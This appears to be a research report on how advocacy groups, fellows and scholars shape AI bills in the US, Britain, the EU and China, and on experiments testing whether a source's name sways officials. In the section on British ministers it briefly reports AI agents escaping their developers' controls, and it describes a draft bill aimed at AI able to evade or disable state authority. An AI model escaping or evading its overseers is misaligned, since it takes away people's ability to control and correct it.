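The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious proposal. It would make developers liable when their models do something unintended that harms a third party. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models, could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. Most of the act would take 18 months to come into force, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

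All three would leave stronger state laws in place, a large change from June, when the leading federal proposal depended on overriding them. Advocacy groups had repeatedly asked for this. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill the following week. Six days later, a coalition sent Senate leaders a letter, published by ARI (2026), with three minimum demands: binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent evaluations, and a federal floor that states could build on. The signatories included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode, which had both been involved in SB 1047, as well as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies.

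The SAFE AI Act meets all three demands. The revised FRONTIER Act does not meet the first, because it sets no binding safety standards. This overlap is weaker evidence of influence than the changes made between June and July, because the demands are so general that many different bills could satisfy them. Much else also happened between the demands and the bills, including more warnings from AI company employees and an election that gave Democrats both houses of Congress.

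There is also no public record of who helped with the new texts. Hashim and colleagues don't name an outside drafter for any of the three. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs published *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) on 19 November, about two weeks before the discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act came out. The three members' staff had probably written much of the bill before releasing the outline, so any outside help with its structure would have come earlier and in private. ARI, Encode and the Institute for Law and AI have all worked closely on federal AI policy, so they are worth asking about these bills, but that work isn't evidence that they wrote them.

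None of the three is likely to become law in its present form. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trahan is still talking to Obernolte, who has not signed on to the revised FRONTIER Act. The December texts are therefore another round of drafts for outside organisations to comment on, but in the next Congress Democrats will decide which bills get a hearing.

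### Specialists inside congressional offices

Outside organisations also send people to Congress. TechCongress, a non-profit, has placed engineers and other technologists in congressional offices since 2016. The Horizon Institute for Public Service started a similar fellowship in 2022 for specialists in AI and other emerging technologies, some of whom go to federal agencies or think tanks instead. The programmes find the candidates, train them and arrange their pay, and the host office decides what they work on.

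A fellowship is the most literal form of the subsidy that Hall and Deardorff described. An office that could not afford an AI specialist gets one for a year or so. The fellow can read a 269-page draft, tell the member which requests from NetChoice or ARI make technical sense, and write a clause herself. Her work then belongs to the office, so no endorsement list, lobbying filing or matching text would show that a fellow had written part of a bill.

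In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was paying for Horizon fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies that were working on AI rules. The foundation had long been concerned about AI catastrophes and had personal and financial ties to leading AI companies. Critics told Politico that the fellows could draw Congress's attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination, and towards licensing rules that would protect those companies from competition.

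Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies or choose fellows for their belief in long-term risks. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in selecting, training or placing the fellows. Two months later Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science, so technology companies as well as safety-minded donors were paying for congressional expertise.

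Horizon's reply answers the charge that a donor was instructing fellows, for which Politico had offered no evidence, but it is weaker on the question of who applies. People who already worry about catastrophic AI risk are more likely to hear of such a fellowship and want it, so a programme can select on merit and still send Congress a group with unusual views. The host offices limit this because they interview candidates and can turn them down. They can also ignore a fellow's advice, although an office that took on a fellow because nobody else there understood AI may find it hard to judge when to do so.

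A fair test would check whether AI bills from offices with fellows put more weight on catastrophic risk than bills from similar offices without fellows. Any difference might not be due to the fellows, because a member who already cares about that risk is more likely to ask for an AI fellow.

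## How do outside drafts enter legislatures in Britain, the European Union and China?

In the United States, an outside organisation with a draft bill needs one legislator willing to introduce it. The same is true in Britain, but the government controls most of the parliamentary time a bill needs to become law. In the European Union, elected legislators normally cannot introduce bills, and in China only certain state bodies and groups of legislators can. These rules affect whether an organisation does better to write a whole bill, an amendment to someone else's, or a draft for officials to consult.

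### Britain's private members' bills

Most British laws begin as government bills. MPs and peers who are not ministers can introduce private members' bills, but most of these fail (Brown, 2023, *Private Members’ Bill on Artificial Intelligence Introduced in House of Lords*). In the House of Commons, they normally have priority on only 13 Fridays in a session, and the 20 MPs who win a ballot get the best places. An opponent can often block a bill by talking until the day's debate ends, and a bill that has not passed by the end of the session usually lapses. In practice, a private member's bill needs ministers to support it or at least not oppose it.

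Government lawyers do not normally draft bills for backbenchers when the government opposes those bills, and the ten MPs who come top of the ballot can claim only £200 each for drafting. A finished text is therefore more useful to a British MP than to a Californian legislator, who can send a rough idea to the Legislative Counsel for drafting.

The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, produced a draft AI bill in 2024. The Labour MP Mick Whitley had already introduced a private member's bill based on the TUC's manifesto on AI at work, according to the TUC (2024). In September 2023 the TUC set up a taskforce to write a fuller bill. Its *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill* (2024) names the drafters as Robin Allen and Dee Masters, barristers at Cloisters Chambers in London, and says a Cambridge University research body, the Minderoo Centre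 for Technology and Democracy, helped with administration. The centre claims a larger role in *Draft law calls for protections at work when employers use AI*, which describes the bill as "co-produced" by all three organisations. The centre's director co-chaired the expert committee that advised the drafters.

According to The Canary, that committee included four MPs from three parties, including Whitley. So the TUC had sympathetic legislators involved before it settled the text, which the Center for AI Policy in Washington never managed. The bill would have made employers consult unions about high-risk uses of AI. It would also have let workers and job applicants ask for an explanation and human review of important decisions made with AI.

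The TUC called its bill "ready-to-go", and Nautilus Federation's *TUC creates draft bill to ensure worker protections* (2024) reported that any government could use it. Labour, the party closest to the unions, won power less than three months after the TUC published the bill. But ministers left the TUC's scheme for AI out of their main employment law, the Employment Rights Act 2025, even though experts had helped draft the scheme and the TUC had friends in the governing party.

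### Lord Holmes's bill

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, got further through Parliament with his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill. Computing's *Artificial Intelligence regulation bill introduced in House of Lords* describes its main proposal, an AI Authority that would coordinate existing regulators and look for gaps between them. The bill would also have required companies using AI to appoint a responsible officer.

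He introduced the bill on 22 November 2023, and it reached its last stage in the Lords on 10 May 2024, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2023). Peers had skipped the line-by-line review, so passing the Lords was a weak test of the text. The bill fell later that month when Parliament dissolved for the general election. Lord Holmes reintroduced it unchanged in March 2025, according to Whittaker's *AI Regulations for the UK?*. This time it got no further than its first reading, a formality without debate.

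Research bodies gave Lord Holmes evidence to support his AI bill. His *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026), from February 2026, quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that had also advised the TUC, as saying that the government's approach was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes". In June he used a short Lords debate to ask ministers for their assessment of the case for such a bill (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He has raised the question with ministers for three years, but no part of his bill has become law.

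### ControlAI's campaign and its bill

ControlAI began its British campaign against superintelligence by recruiting parliamentarians. From late 2024, about three of its staff requested meetings with MPs, peers and members of the devolved legislatures. By May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed a statement calling for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* About half of those who did not already support the cause signed after a meeting.

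The post compares this with eight other British campaigns and finds it among the fastest. Its writers disclose that they belong to a community that works with ControlAI and that they let ControlAI comment on a draft. The numbers are fairly easy to accept because ControlAI publishes most of the names, but how much support a signature shows is less clear. The statement describes superintelligence as a threat to security but calls only for regulation that the government had already promised, so someone could sign it and still oppose a ban. About 46 of the 650 MPs signed it.

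A campaign like this can lead to a law. Friends of the Earth began campaigning for a climate bill in 2005, and 412 MPs signed a motion in support, which persuaded ministers to legislate. The government announced its own bill 18 months after the campaign began, and Parliament passed it in 2008.

ControlAI had much less contact with ministers than the industry did. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and companies or their allies over about the same period, and roughly one with ControlAI. ControlAI says it also briefed the prime minister's office and gave it a draft bill.

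ControlAI's supporters in Parliament began to act in 2026. In January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened a Lords debate on an international moratorium on superintelligence by thanking ControlAI for its support, according to Parallel Parliament. Few American legislators acknowledge outside help so openly. In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel, working with ControlAI, proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment would have let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. Because the government will find time for its own bill, an amendment to it has an advantage over a private member's bill.

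On 8 September Sobel also introduced ControlAI's own bill, which the group wrote with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, as published in draft, defines superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can displace, evade or disable the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police.

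Because nobody can wait until such a system exists, the draft also controls three kinds of "precursor":

- **Resources.** The government would designate large suppliers of computing power, who would have to record who their customers are and what they use it for.
- **Skills.** Developers would have to take precautions against improving a model's ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology without meaningful human direction.
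- **Accelerants.** Deliberately working towards AI that does AI research largely by itself would be a crime.

Individuals who intentionally or recklessly developed superintelligence could go to prison for life. Companies could have to pay £18 million or 10 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and a court would have the model destroyed.

The offence of helping to develop superintelligence includes work designed to materially improve one of the listed skills, and good intentions are no defence. A company that trained a model to break into its clients' networks by itself, so that the clients could fix the weaknesses, might commit a crime punishable by life imprisonment. But another part of the draft requires precautions for improvements in the same skills, with a fine for failing to take them. A court would have to reconcile the two parts.

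The published draft also contains mistakes in its cross-references. For example, the clause that sets the fine for ignoring the precautions cites a subsection about how often a minister must review them, but the offence appears two subsections later. These mistakes are easy to correct, but the draft didn't go through a public drafting office, such as California's, that could have caught them.

The government refused to support the bill, saying it was not the "right approach" (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Such bills usually fail for lack of government support and time, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Sobel had a more modest aim than enactment, writing in July that the bill would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep".

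### What British ministers will legislate for

The government changed its position during the autumn, but did not move towards a ban. In July a minister answered a question in the Lords about AI legislation by pointing to a "regulation for growth Bill", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Howse's *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (2026) reported that by early September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. On 12 October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the government would consider using the cyber bill to deal with AI risks, including loss of control.

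A week later the government proposed its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a power to find out how AI security incidents happen, with the details left to later regulations. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the amendment as giving very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Both descriptions could be right, because a government can want a power for a narrow purpose and still write it broadly.

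Seven months earlier, ControlAI's supporters had used the same bill to propose emergency powers over AI, and their amendment also called for a report on the causes of AI emergencies. They may have helped ministers to see that the bill could include AI rules. But in the intervening months, AI agents had escaped their developers' controls in several widely reported incidents, which gave ministers a reason to act regardless of what ControlAI had done. The government's amendment also appears to omit the shutdown power, which was the main point of Sobel's amendment.

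Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee then asked for much more. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI and listed ten gaps. The missing measures include powers to inspect models before release, compulsory incident reporting and a power to stop a model's deployment. Such committees take and publish evidence from outside organisations, so research bodies can influence their recommendations without a bill.

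On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law of that kind. He told the BBC that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it made testing before release compulsory (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*). Officials also feared that the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. The committee had used the institute's position to argue the opposite, since the institute's access depends on the companies' goodwill, which they can withdraw at any time. Reynolds's fear is reasonable for a country whose leading suppliers are abroad, but it would also be a reason never to pass such a law, however good the draft.

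### The European Union: changing someone else's text

Under the EU's treaties, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can normally propose a law. The European Parliament can ask for one, and so can a million citizens through a formal petition, but the Commission may refuse if it gives reasons. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then amend the proposal and negotiate a common text. An outside organisation therefore cannot normally have a member of the Parliament introduce its model bill. It can advise the Commission before the proposal, and afterwards it can suggest amendments to members of the Parliament and to national governments.

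The AI Act went through all of these stages. In 2018 the Commission appointed 52 people from companies, universities and civil society to an expert group on AI, whose ethical guidelines influenced the proposal. One member was Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. The Commission held a public consultation in 2020 and published its proposal in April 2021.

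The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. Most duties depended on a system's intended purpose, so software for choosing job applicants would be high-risk and a spam filter would not. A large language model has no single purpose, so its developer might have had no duties, while a small company that built a hiring tool on the model would have been responsible for faults it could not see or fix.

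The Future of Life Institute raised this problem in its response to the proposal in August 2021. The text then changed at each stage.

| Text | How it treated general-purpose AI |
|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | No specific rules |
| Council draft, November 2021 | Mentioned, but exempt unless someone gave the system a purpose the law covered |
| Council position, December 2022 | High-risk duties for systems that others could use for high-risk purposes, adapted by the Commission later |
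| Parliament position, June 2023 | Developers of "foundation models" must assess and reduce risks |
| Final law, agreed December 2023 | Documentation and copyright duties for most models; safety duties for the most capable |

Large technology companies argued instead that the duties should fall on whoever put a model to a risky use. In a 2022 paper to EU officials, later published by Time magazine, OpenAI wrote, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system." Companies also had more access to officials. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, counted 97 meetings about AI between senior Commission officials and outsiders in 2023, of which 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society.

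Civil society groups wanted different things. In late 2021 more than 100 of them, led by European Digital Rights, issued joint demands that focused on bans, such as one on facial recognition in public places, and on people's right to complain. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, an American research body that often criticises the focus on extinction, published a brief with more than 50 experts and organisations opposing an exemption for general-purpose AI. The Future of Life Institute also opposed the exemption, but AI Now's concern was harm that AI was already causing.

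France, Germany and Italy nearly got the rules removed late in the negotiations. In November 2023 they proposed that developers of foundation models should only have to follow codes of conduct that they wrote themselves. France had a promising AI company, Mistral, whose advisers included Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. After three days of talks in December, the negotiators agreed on two levels of rules. Every developer must document its models, with some exemptions for open ones. A model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", so its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

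It is unclear how much of this was due to the Future of Life Institute. The Council had been drafting rules on general-purpose AI for a year when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. This timing is consistent with early influence from groups that had noticed the gap, even though the Council first proposed an exemption. The institute was not alone in noticing it, since OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020 and academics were writing about the same problem. ChatGPT made general-purpose AI famous, and probably better explains why the Parliament went so much further in 2023.

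Outside experts had a more direct role after the law passed. The act left the details to a code of practice, and the Commission appointed independent academics and other specialists to write it. Yoshua Bengio helped to lead the work on safety, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. The code came out in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the law. Most leading American developers signed, but Meta refused.

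### China: drafts for officials to consult

The National People's Congress, China's legislature, meets in full once a year, and its Standing Committee passes most laws in between. The State Council, China's cabinet, can submit bills, as can the highest courts, the legislature's own committees and a few other state bodies. Groups of at least 30 deputies or ten Standing Committee members can also do so. In practice, a ministry or a legislative committee usually writes the text. Chinese law lets these bodies bring in experts for technical subjects, or ask a university or research institute to produce a draft. Scholars also publish complete drafts without being asked, hoping officials will use them.

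Two groups of scholars did this for AI. In June 2023 the State Council put an AI law on its list of bills to prepare. Two months later a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, led by the legal scholar Zhou Hui, published a model law. The academy reports to the State Council, so it is much closer to government than a Western think tank is. Under the model law, a new national AI office would keep a "negative list" of risky kinds of AI. Companies would need a licence to develop or offer anything on the list, but would only have to register for everything else. A second version in April 2024 did more to encourage open-source AI.

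In March 2024 a group of mostly university jurists, led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, published a rival draft of 96 articles. It puts stricter duties on "critical" AI, such as systems used in essential infrastructure and the most powerful general models. It also sets separate rules for AI in settings such as courts and medicine, and would let developers train models on copyrighted material under certain conditions. Both drafts try to promote the industry as well as regulate it, but the jurists' draft relies less than the academy's on permission in advance and more on duties that continue while a system is in use.

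Neither of the two Chinese expert drafts has official standing. Some foreign reports mistook them for government drafts, which is easy to do because they have numbered articles and are titled as laws. They are better evidence of which options Chinese experts consider acceptable than of what the legislature will pass.

For some time the official plans moved away from a general AI law. The State Council listed one again in 2024, but its 2025 plan mentioned only legislative work on the "healthy development" of AI. China kept writing narrower rules, such as a requirement to label AI-generated content, which took effect in September 2025. In October 2025 the Standing Committee amended the Cybersecurity Law to add an article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring, but does not create a licence or a new regulator.

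Then on 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. This makes the scholars' drafts more useful again, since officials in a hurry could borrow from them. The agency did not say whether China wants one general law or several narrow ones, and only a general law would need a structure like the ones the scholars designed.

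### What counts as success

Whether a draft becomes law is a poor measure of an outside organisation's success in any of the three systems. By that measure, the TUC, Lord Holmes, ControlAI and both groups of Chinese scholars have all failed, and European groups had no way to succeed.

In Britain, an organisation succeeds when ministers adopt its aim, as they did with Friends of the Earth's climate bill. A private member's bill can help by giving campaigners a debate, a date and a text for journalists to describe. An amendment to a government bill has a better chance of changing the law, even if ministers reject it and write a weaker version. ControlAI has so far had a clearer effect on parliamentary debate than on legislation.

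European organisations succeed by getting words into an amendment and keeping them there until the final negotiation. This takes years of involvement and enough staff to follow three institutions, which favours companies. Influence is also easier to study, because drafts from the Council and the Parliament are public or soon leak. A researcher can date each change to the text on general-purpose AI and compare it with what each group had asked for.

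Influence is hardest to see in China, where most drafting happens in private and officials can use a scholar's clause without saying so. When an official AI bill appears, the first sign of the scholars' influence would be a negative list or a category of "critical" AI. Even that would be weak evidence, because the scholars may have written what they already knew officials wanted.

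## Does the name of the organisation change how officials judge a proposal?

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53, which drew on a university-led report. The two bills differed too much in content to show how much the names of the professors behind the report mattered. An experimenter can isolate the effect of the name by giving officials the same text with different authors listed.

Political scientists call a name a "source cue" when readers use it as a shortcut for judging a text. A source cue could affect whether an official reads a proposal, how credible she finds it, and whether she supports or acts on it. These effects don't always occur together. Officials readily rate think tanks and interest groups as less credible, but in some experiments those groups' arguments affected them just as much.

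### Getting legislators' attention

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested how to interest American legislators in AI policy. In late 2021 they and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Each office received one of six messages, chosen at random, with an invitation to a webinar. Some messages told a story, such as how police wrongly arrested Robert Williams because of facial recognition software. Others gave facts and included a fact sheet. The rest only described the think tank and linked to its website.

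Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by whether offices clicked on the material, registered for the webinar or attended it. Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories by 34 percent, compared with the messages about the think tank alone. Messages about economic competition did no better than messages about ethics.

These are relative increases, so their practical size depends on how many offices would have responded anyway. For example, if 5 percent of offices engaged with the message about the think tank, a 28 percent increase would bring that to 6.4 percent.

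Offices in well-staffed legislatures engaged more than others. Outside help is of little use to an office whose staff have no time to open a fact sheet, although Hall and Deardorff's subsidy theory might suggest that offices with fewer staff would engage more.

Every message came from the same think tank, so the experiment can't show whether a university or a company would have got more replies. The messages about the organisation did worst, which may mean that legislators cared more about AI than about who was writing. Another possible explanation is that a fact sheet is a better reason to click than an organisation's home page.

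Clicks also don't show whether an official agrees with a message. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* that stories could reduce state legislators' support for early childcare policies. An advocacy group that chose its message by counting clicks could send one that loses votes.

### The same research under different names

In *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?*, Doberstein (2016) asked 701 policy analysts in four Canadian provincial governments to read summaries of research and rate how credible each one was. The research was on the minimum wage and on income splitting, which lets couples share their income for tax purposes. Many of the analysts saw a summary to which Doberstein had randomly assigned a false author.

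Analysts rated the same text higher when they thought it came from academics than when they thought it came from a think tank or an advocacy group. In Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?*, Doberstein describes the first round of the experiment in British Columbia and gives two examples of how large the difference could be.

The first text was a report by the Fraser Institute, a prominent right-wing think tank, against raising the minimum wage. When it was attributed to the institute, it got the lowest average rating of all the minimum wage texts. When Doberstein attributed it to University of Toronto academics, the odds that an analyst would choose a higher rating rose by nearly 300 percent, which means they almost quadrupled. For example, if 20 of every 100 analysts had rated the original "somewhat credible" or better (odds of 20 to 80), nearly 50 would do so after the change.

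University of Toronto economists wrote the second text, and analysts thought highly of it. When Doberstein instead attributed it to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-wing think tank, the odds of a higher rating fell by 68 percent. If 80 of every 100 analysts had rated it favourably before the change, about 56 would do so after it.

Academics came first overall, then think tanks, then advocacy groups such as business federations and labour organisations. *The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research* (2017) reports the same pattern in three more provinces, where analysts also found sources they saw as ideological much less credible. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on one province's civil service, although both rounds used the same kind of test.

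Doberstein thinks analysts are right to be wary of organisations whose findings always suit their politics, but may not be questioning academics enough. Analysts have a reasonable case for using the name, because a short summary leaves out most of how the authors did the research. An analyst who knows that a think tank always opposes minimum wages can guess that it left out some contrary evidence. But if the name can change ratings this much, analysts are probably also dismissing some good work because of it.

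The experiment measured only what analysts said about credibility. They did not have to recommend a policy, and the question was likely to make them think about the source.

### How much does funding matter?

An organisation's name can also tell readers who pays for its work. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, surveyed academic economists and a representative sample of Americans. Participants read the main finding of a published article and said how much they believed it. They then learned of a possible conflict of interest and said how this changed their view. On average, their trust in the finding fell by 28 percent.

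Barrios and colleagues estimate that readers value a paper with a conflict 39 percent less than an identical one without. This discount is larger than the fall in trust because readers suspect some authors of having conflicts before anyone tells them. A simplified version of the calculation shows why. In one leading economics journal, 39 percent of recent papers had a potential conflict (it is a coincidence that the two figures match). Let N be the value of a paper without a conflict and C the value of a paper with one. A reader who doesn't know which kind she has should value it at the average:

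T = 0.61N + 0.39C

Learning of the conflict cuts T by 28 percent, so C = 0.72T. Combining the two equations gives C ≈ 0.61N, so C is about 39 percent lower than N.

The size of a consulting fee made little difference to trust. A fee of $10,000 reduced trust by 37 percent, and a fee of $1 million reduced it by 44 percent. The right to review the results mattered more. Trust fell by 52 percent when a company supplied private data and kept that right, but rose by 12 percent when the company gave it up.

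Some of this suspicion is justified. Barrios and colleagues combined reviews of medical research and found that industry-sponsored studies were 1.4 times as likely as others to report statistically significant results that benefited the sponsor.

The participants were judging academic papers, not bills, and presumably few of them were government officials. Still, the finding on data matters for AI policy because developers hold much of the evidence about their own models. A research body that studies a company's private data may protect its reputation better by refusing to let the company review its work than by accepting a smaller grant.

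### Chilean politicians and interest groups

If officials trust interest groups less, those groups' arguments should also persuade them less. In *Unreliable yet influential?*, Cruz tested this in 2022 on about 300 Chilean politicians, from local councillors to members of Congress. About 13 percent of the politicians who received the invitation took part.

Cruz first asked the politicians to rate how much a colleague like themselves would trust various sources. This indirect wording makes it easier to admit to a view that might look bad. On a seven-point scale, an academic and a government environmental agency averaged 5.5, and four interest groups averaged 4.3. Left-wing politicians trusted a bank workers' union more than right-wing politicians did, and an association of private banks less.

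The politicians then read short descriptions of three invented policies, each with benefits and drawbacks, and rated each policy out of ten. The text differed between politicians only in the name of the critic who pointed out the drawbacks. Policies should have received lower ratings when the critic was more trusted.

| Policy | Critic | Trust in critic (out of 7) | Rating of policy (out of 10) |
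|---|---|---|---|
| Housing density | University academic | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| Housing density | Invented housing association | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Nuclear energy | Government environmental agency | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Nuclear energy | Oceana, an environmental group | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Banking rules | Bank workers' union | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| Banking rules | Association of private banks | 3.6 | 6.2 |

None of the differences in policy ratings was statistically significant. When Cruz combined the three policies, each extra point of trust in the critic was associated with a rating 0.06 points higher, which is indistinguishable from zero. If trust made criticism more effective, the rating would have been lower. A group's criticism was also no more effective among people who shared its politics.

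This evidence is weaker than it first appears. In two of the three cases, criticism from the more trusted critic lowered ratings slightly more, as the theory predicts. The banking proposal was rated lower after criticism from the better-trusted union, which fits the prediction, although Cruz describes the result as going against it. The sample was also small, so the true difference for nuclear energy could plausibly be anything from zero to about one point out of ten.

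The experiment also had no group that read about the policies without the criticism. Cruz could show that criticism from the interest groups had about as much effect as criticism from the academic or the agency, but not that any of it had an effect.

### Spanish mayors and an easy policy

García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption*, measured what officials did as well as what they said. They randomly divided 5,678 Spanish municipalities into six groups and emailed mayors and tourism councillors in five of them. The email described an earlier experiment in which better Wikipedia pages had increased overnight stays in Spanish towns by 9 percent. It recommended adding photographs and details of festivals and landmarks to the municipality's page, which costs almost nothing and is not politically divisive.

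The emails all gave the same advice but named different sources: a conservative think tank, a progressive think tank, a left-wing or right-wing newspaper, or a professor at the London School of Economics (LSE). Recipients saw the source's name only after opening the email, and then had to click a link to read the full text. At least one official clicked in about 12 percent of municipalities, and the name made no significant difference to this rate. The name therefore seems to have had little effect on whether officials paid attention to the advice.

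The organisation's name did affect what officials did next. Over about seven months, a recommended change appeared on the pages of 2.6 percent of the municipalities that received no email. Advice from an institution on the mayor's side of politics raised this share by 1.7 percentage points, or about 65 percent. Advice from the other side raised it by 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. Advice from the LSE raised it by 0.9 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from either no effect or the effect of an institution on the mayor's side.

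Only about 4 percent of municipalities followed the nearly free advice, even when it had an ally's name on it. Researchers whom the team had asked to predict the results expected allies to persuade 34 percent.

A follow-up survey helps to explain why the name mattered. The team told Spanish local politicians about a study in *Science* which had found that road signs showing the number of traffic deaths cause more accidents, a result almost none of them had expected. The politicians were 18 percentage points more likely to believe the study if a think tank on their own side presented it than if one on the other side did. The LSE's advantage over the opposing think tank was similar, at 21 points.

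A university's name may therefore be as effective as an ally's at getting officials to believe a finding, but it may be less effective at getting them to act on it. The evidence for a difference in action is thin, because the gap between 0.9 and 1.7 points may be chance and the two experiments were about different policies.

### Briefing legislators in person

*Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) is the closest of these studies to the everyday work of an organisation promoting a bill. Zelizer worked as an unpaid intern for a southern state legislature's veterans' caucus, an informal group of members from both parties. In 2015 Zelizer randomly chose four of 16 real bills for each of 76 legislators and briefed each legislator in person on those four, using a one-page summary of each. One bill would have stopped military training courses from using up students' scholarships.

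Legislators cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills that Zelizer briefed them on and 8.1 percent of the others. In other words, as Zelizer said on the Niskanen Center's podcast *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), it took talks with about 20 legislators to win one more cosponsor. The briefings also affected legislators' officemates, and a second experiment helped to show that this effect was about 60 percent as large as the effect on the legislators who were briefed.

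The briefings mainly influenced legislators who often supported the bill author's other bills. Hall and Deardorff expected lobbyists to concentrate on such allies because allies need help rather than persuasion. Zelizer's result suggests that allies also need information, since many did not cosponsor a bill they were likely to favour until someone explained it.

One bill contained a serious drafting error, which the briefing pointed out. Among legislators who were not briefed on it, 93 percent later voted for the corrected bill, and support was about 17 points lower among those who were. This is only one bill, which Zelizer singled out after the event, but it suggests that legislators were listening to the content and not just doing the caucus a favour, and that an early mistake can lose a bill votes even after its author fixes it.

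Zelizer did not vary who gave the briefing, so the experiment measures only the effect of information from a trusted insider. All 76 legislators accepted a meeting, which an unknown advocacy group could not expect.

### Which think tanks do committees cite?

American government bodies use think tanks' work despite officials' low opinion of think tanks. Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026), in *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, traced citations among about 2 million policy documents from 1998 to 2021. When American government bodies cited a policy document that drew on scientific research, the document came from a think tank more often than from another government body or an international organisation. The documents they cited that contained no citations to science came mostly from other parts of government.

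Congressional committees also cited left-leaning think tanks more when Democrats controlled the chamber and right-leaning ones more when Republicans did. Kim and colleagues found less political segregation among documents that cited scientific research, so a think tank may reach more of the other side by citing research. But think tanks that cite research may differ in other ways that explain this finding.

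Citations show that officials who might consider a professor more credible can still find a think tank's work useful. Think tanks often write specifically to address the question before a committee, which a professor may not have written about. A citation doesn't show that a report persuaded the committee, because a committee can look for a report that supports what it has already decided.

### How can a distrusted group still persuade?

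The politicians in Cruz's study distrusted interest groups but gave their arguments as much weight as anyone else's. One explanation is that a politician asked how much she trusts a bank association has little to go on except its name, but when she reads its objection to a new banking rule, she can also consider whether the objection makes sense.

Other research supports this. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) asked people to rate policy proposals, then showed them messages about those proposals that were labelled as written by an AI model, labelled as written by a human expert, or left unlabelled. The AI label did not make a message less persuasive. In *What policymakers want* (2026), Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos showed policymakers descriptions of research that varied in several ways at once. The size of a programme's effect, the local context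 and the feasibility of the policy influenced their recommendations most.

If this explanation is right, names should matter more when readers can't check a claim for themselves. The Spanish survey fits this, since nobody can tell by reasoning alone whether road signs cause accidents. Doberstein's experiment fits too, because analysts saw only a summary of the research. But these studies also differed in country, subject and type of official, so comparing them isn't a proper test. That would require varying both the name and how easily readers could check the claim.

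Cruz suggests a simpler explanation, that the politicians barely noticed the name in a short text. Rating the same sources a few minutes earlier should have made the names stand out, but the politicians may have been reading quickly. The name did make a difference in the Spanish emails, which displayed the institution's logo and a description of its politics. A weak cue could therefore explain at least part of Cruz's result.

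The politicians may also have made up their minds before reading anything. The Living Library's *The Role of Evidence in Politics* summarises an experiment in which politicians interpreted information in line with their existing attitudes, and did so even more when they got more evidence. If the same happened here, the academic and the bank association would look equally persuasive because neither had changed anyone's mind. Cruz's design can't rule this out. Zelizer's results are evidence against it as a general rule, since a short briefing changed what legislators did, but few members had firm views on the subjects of those bills.

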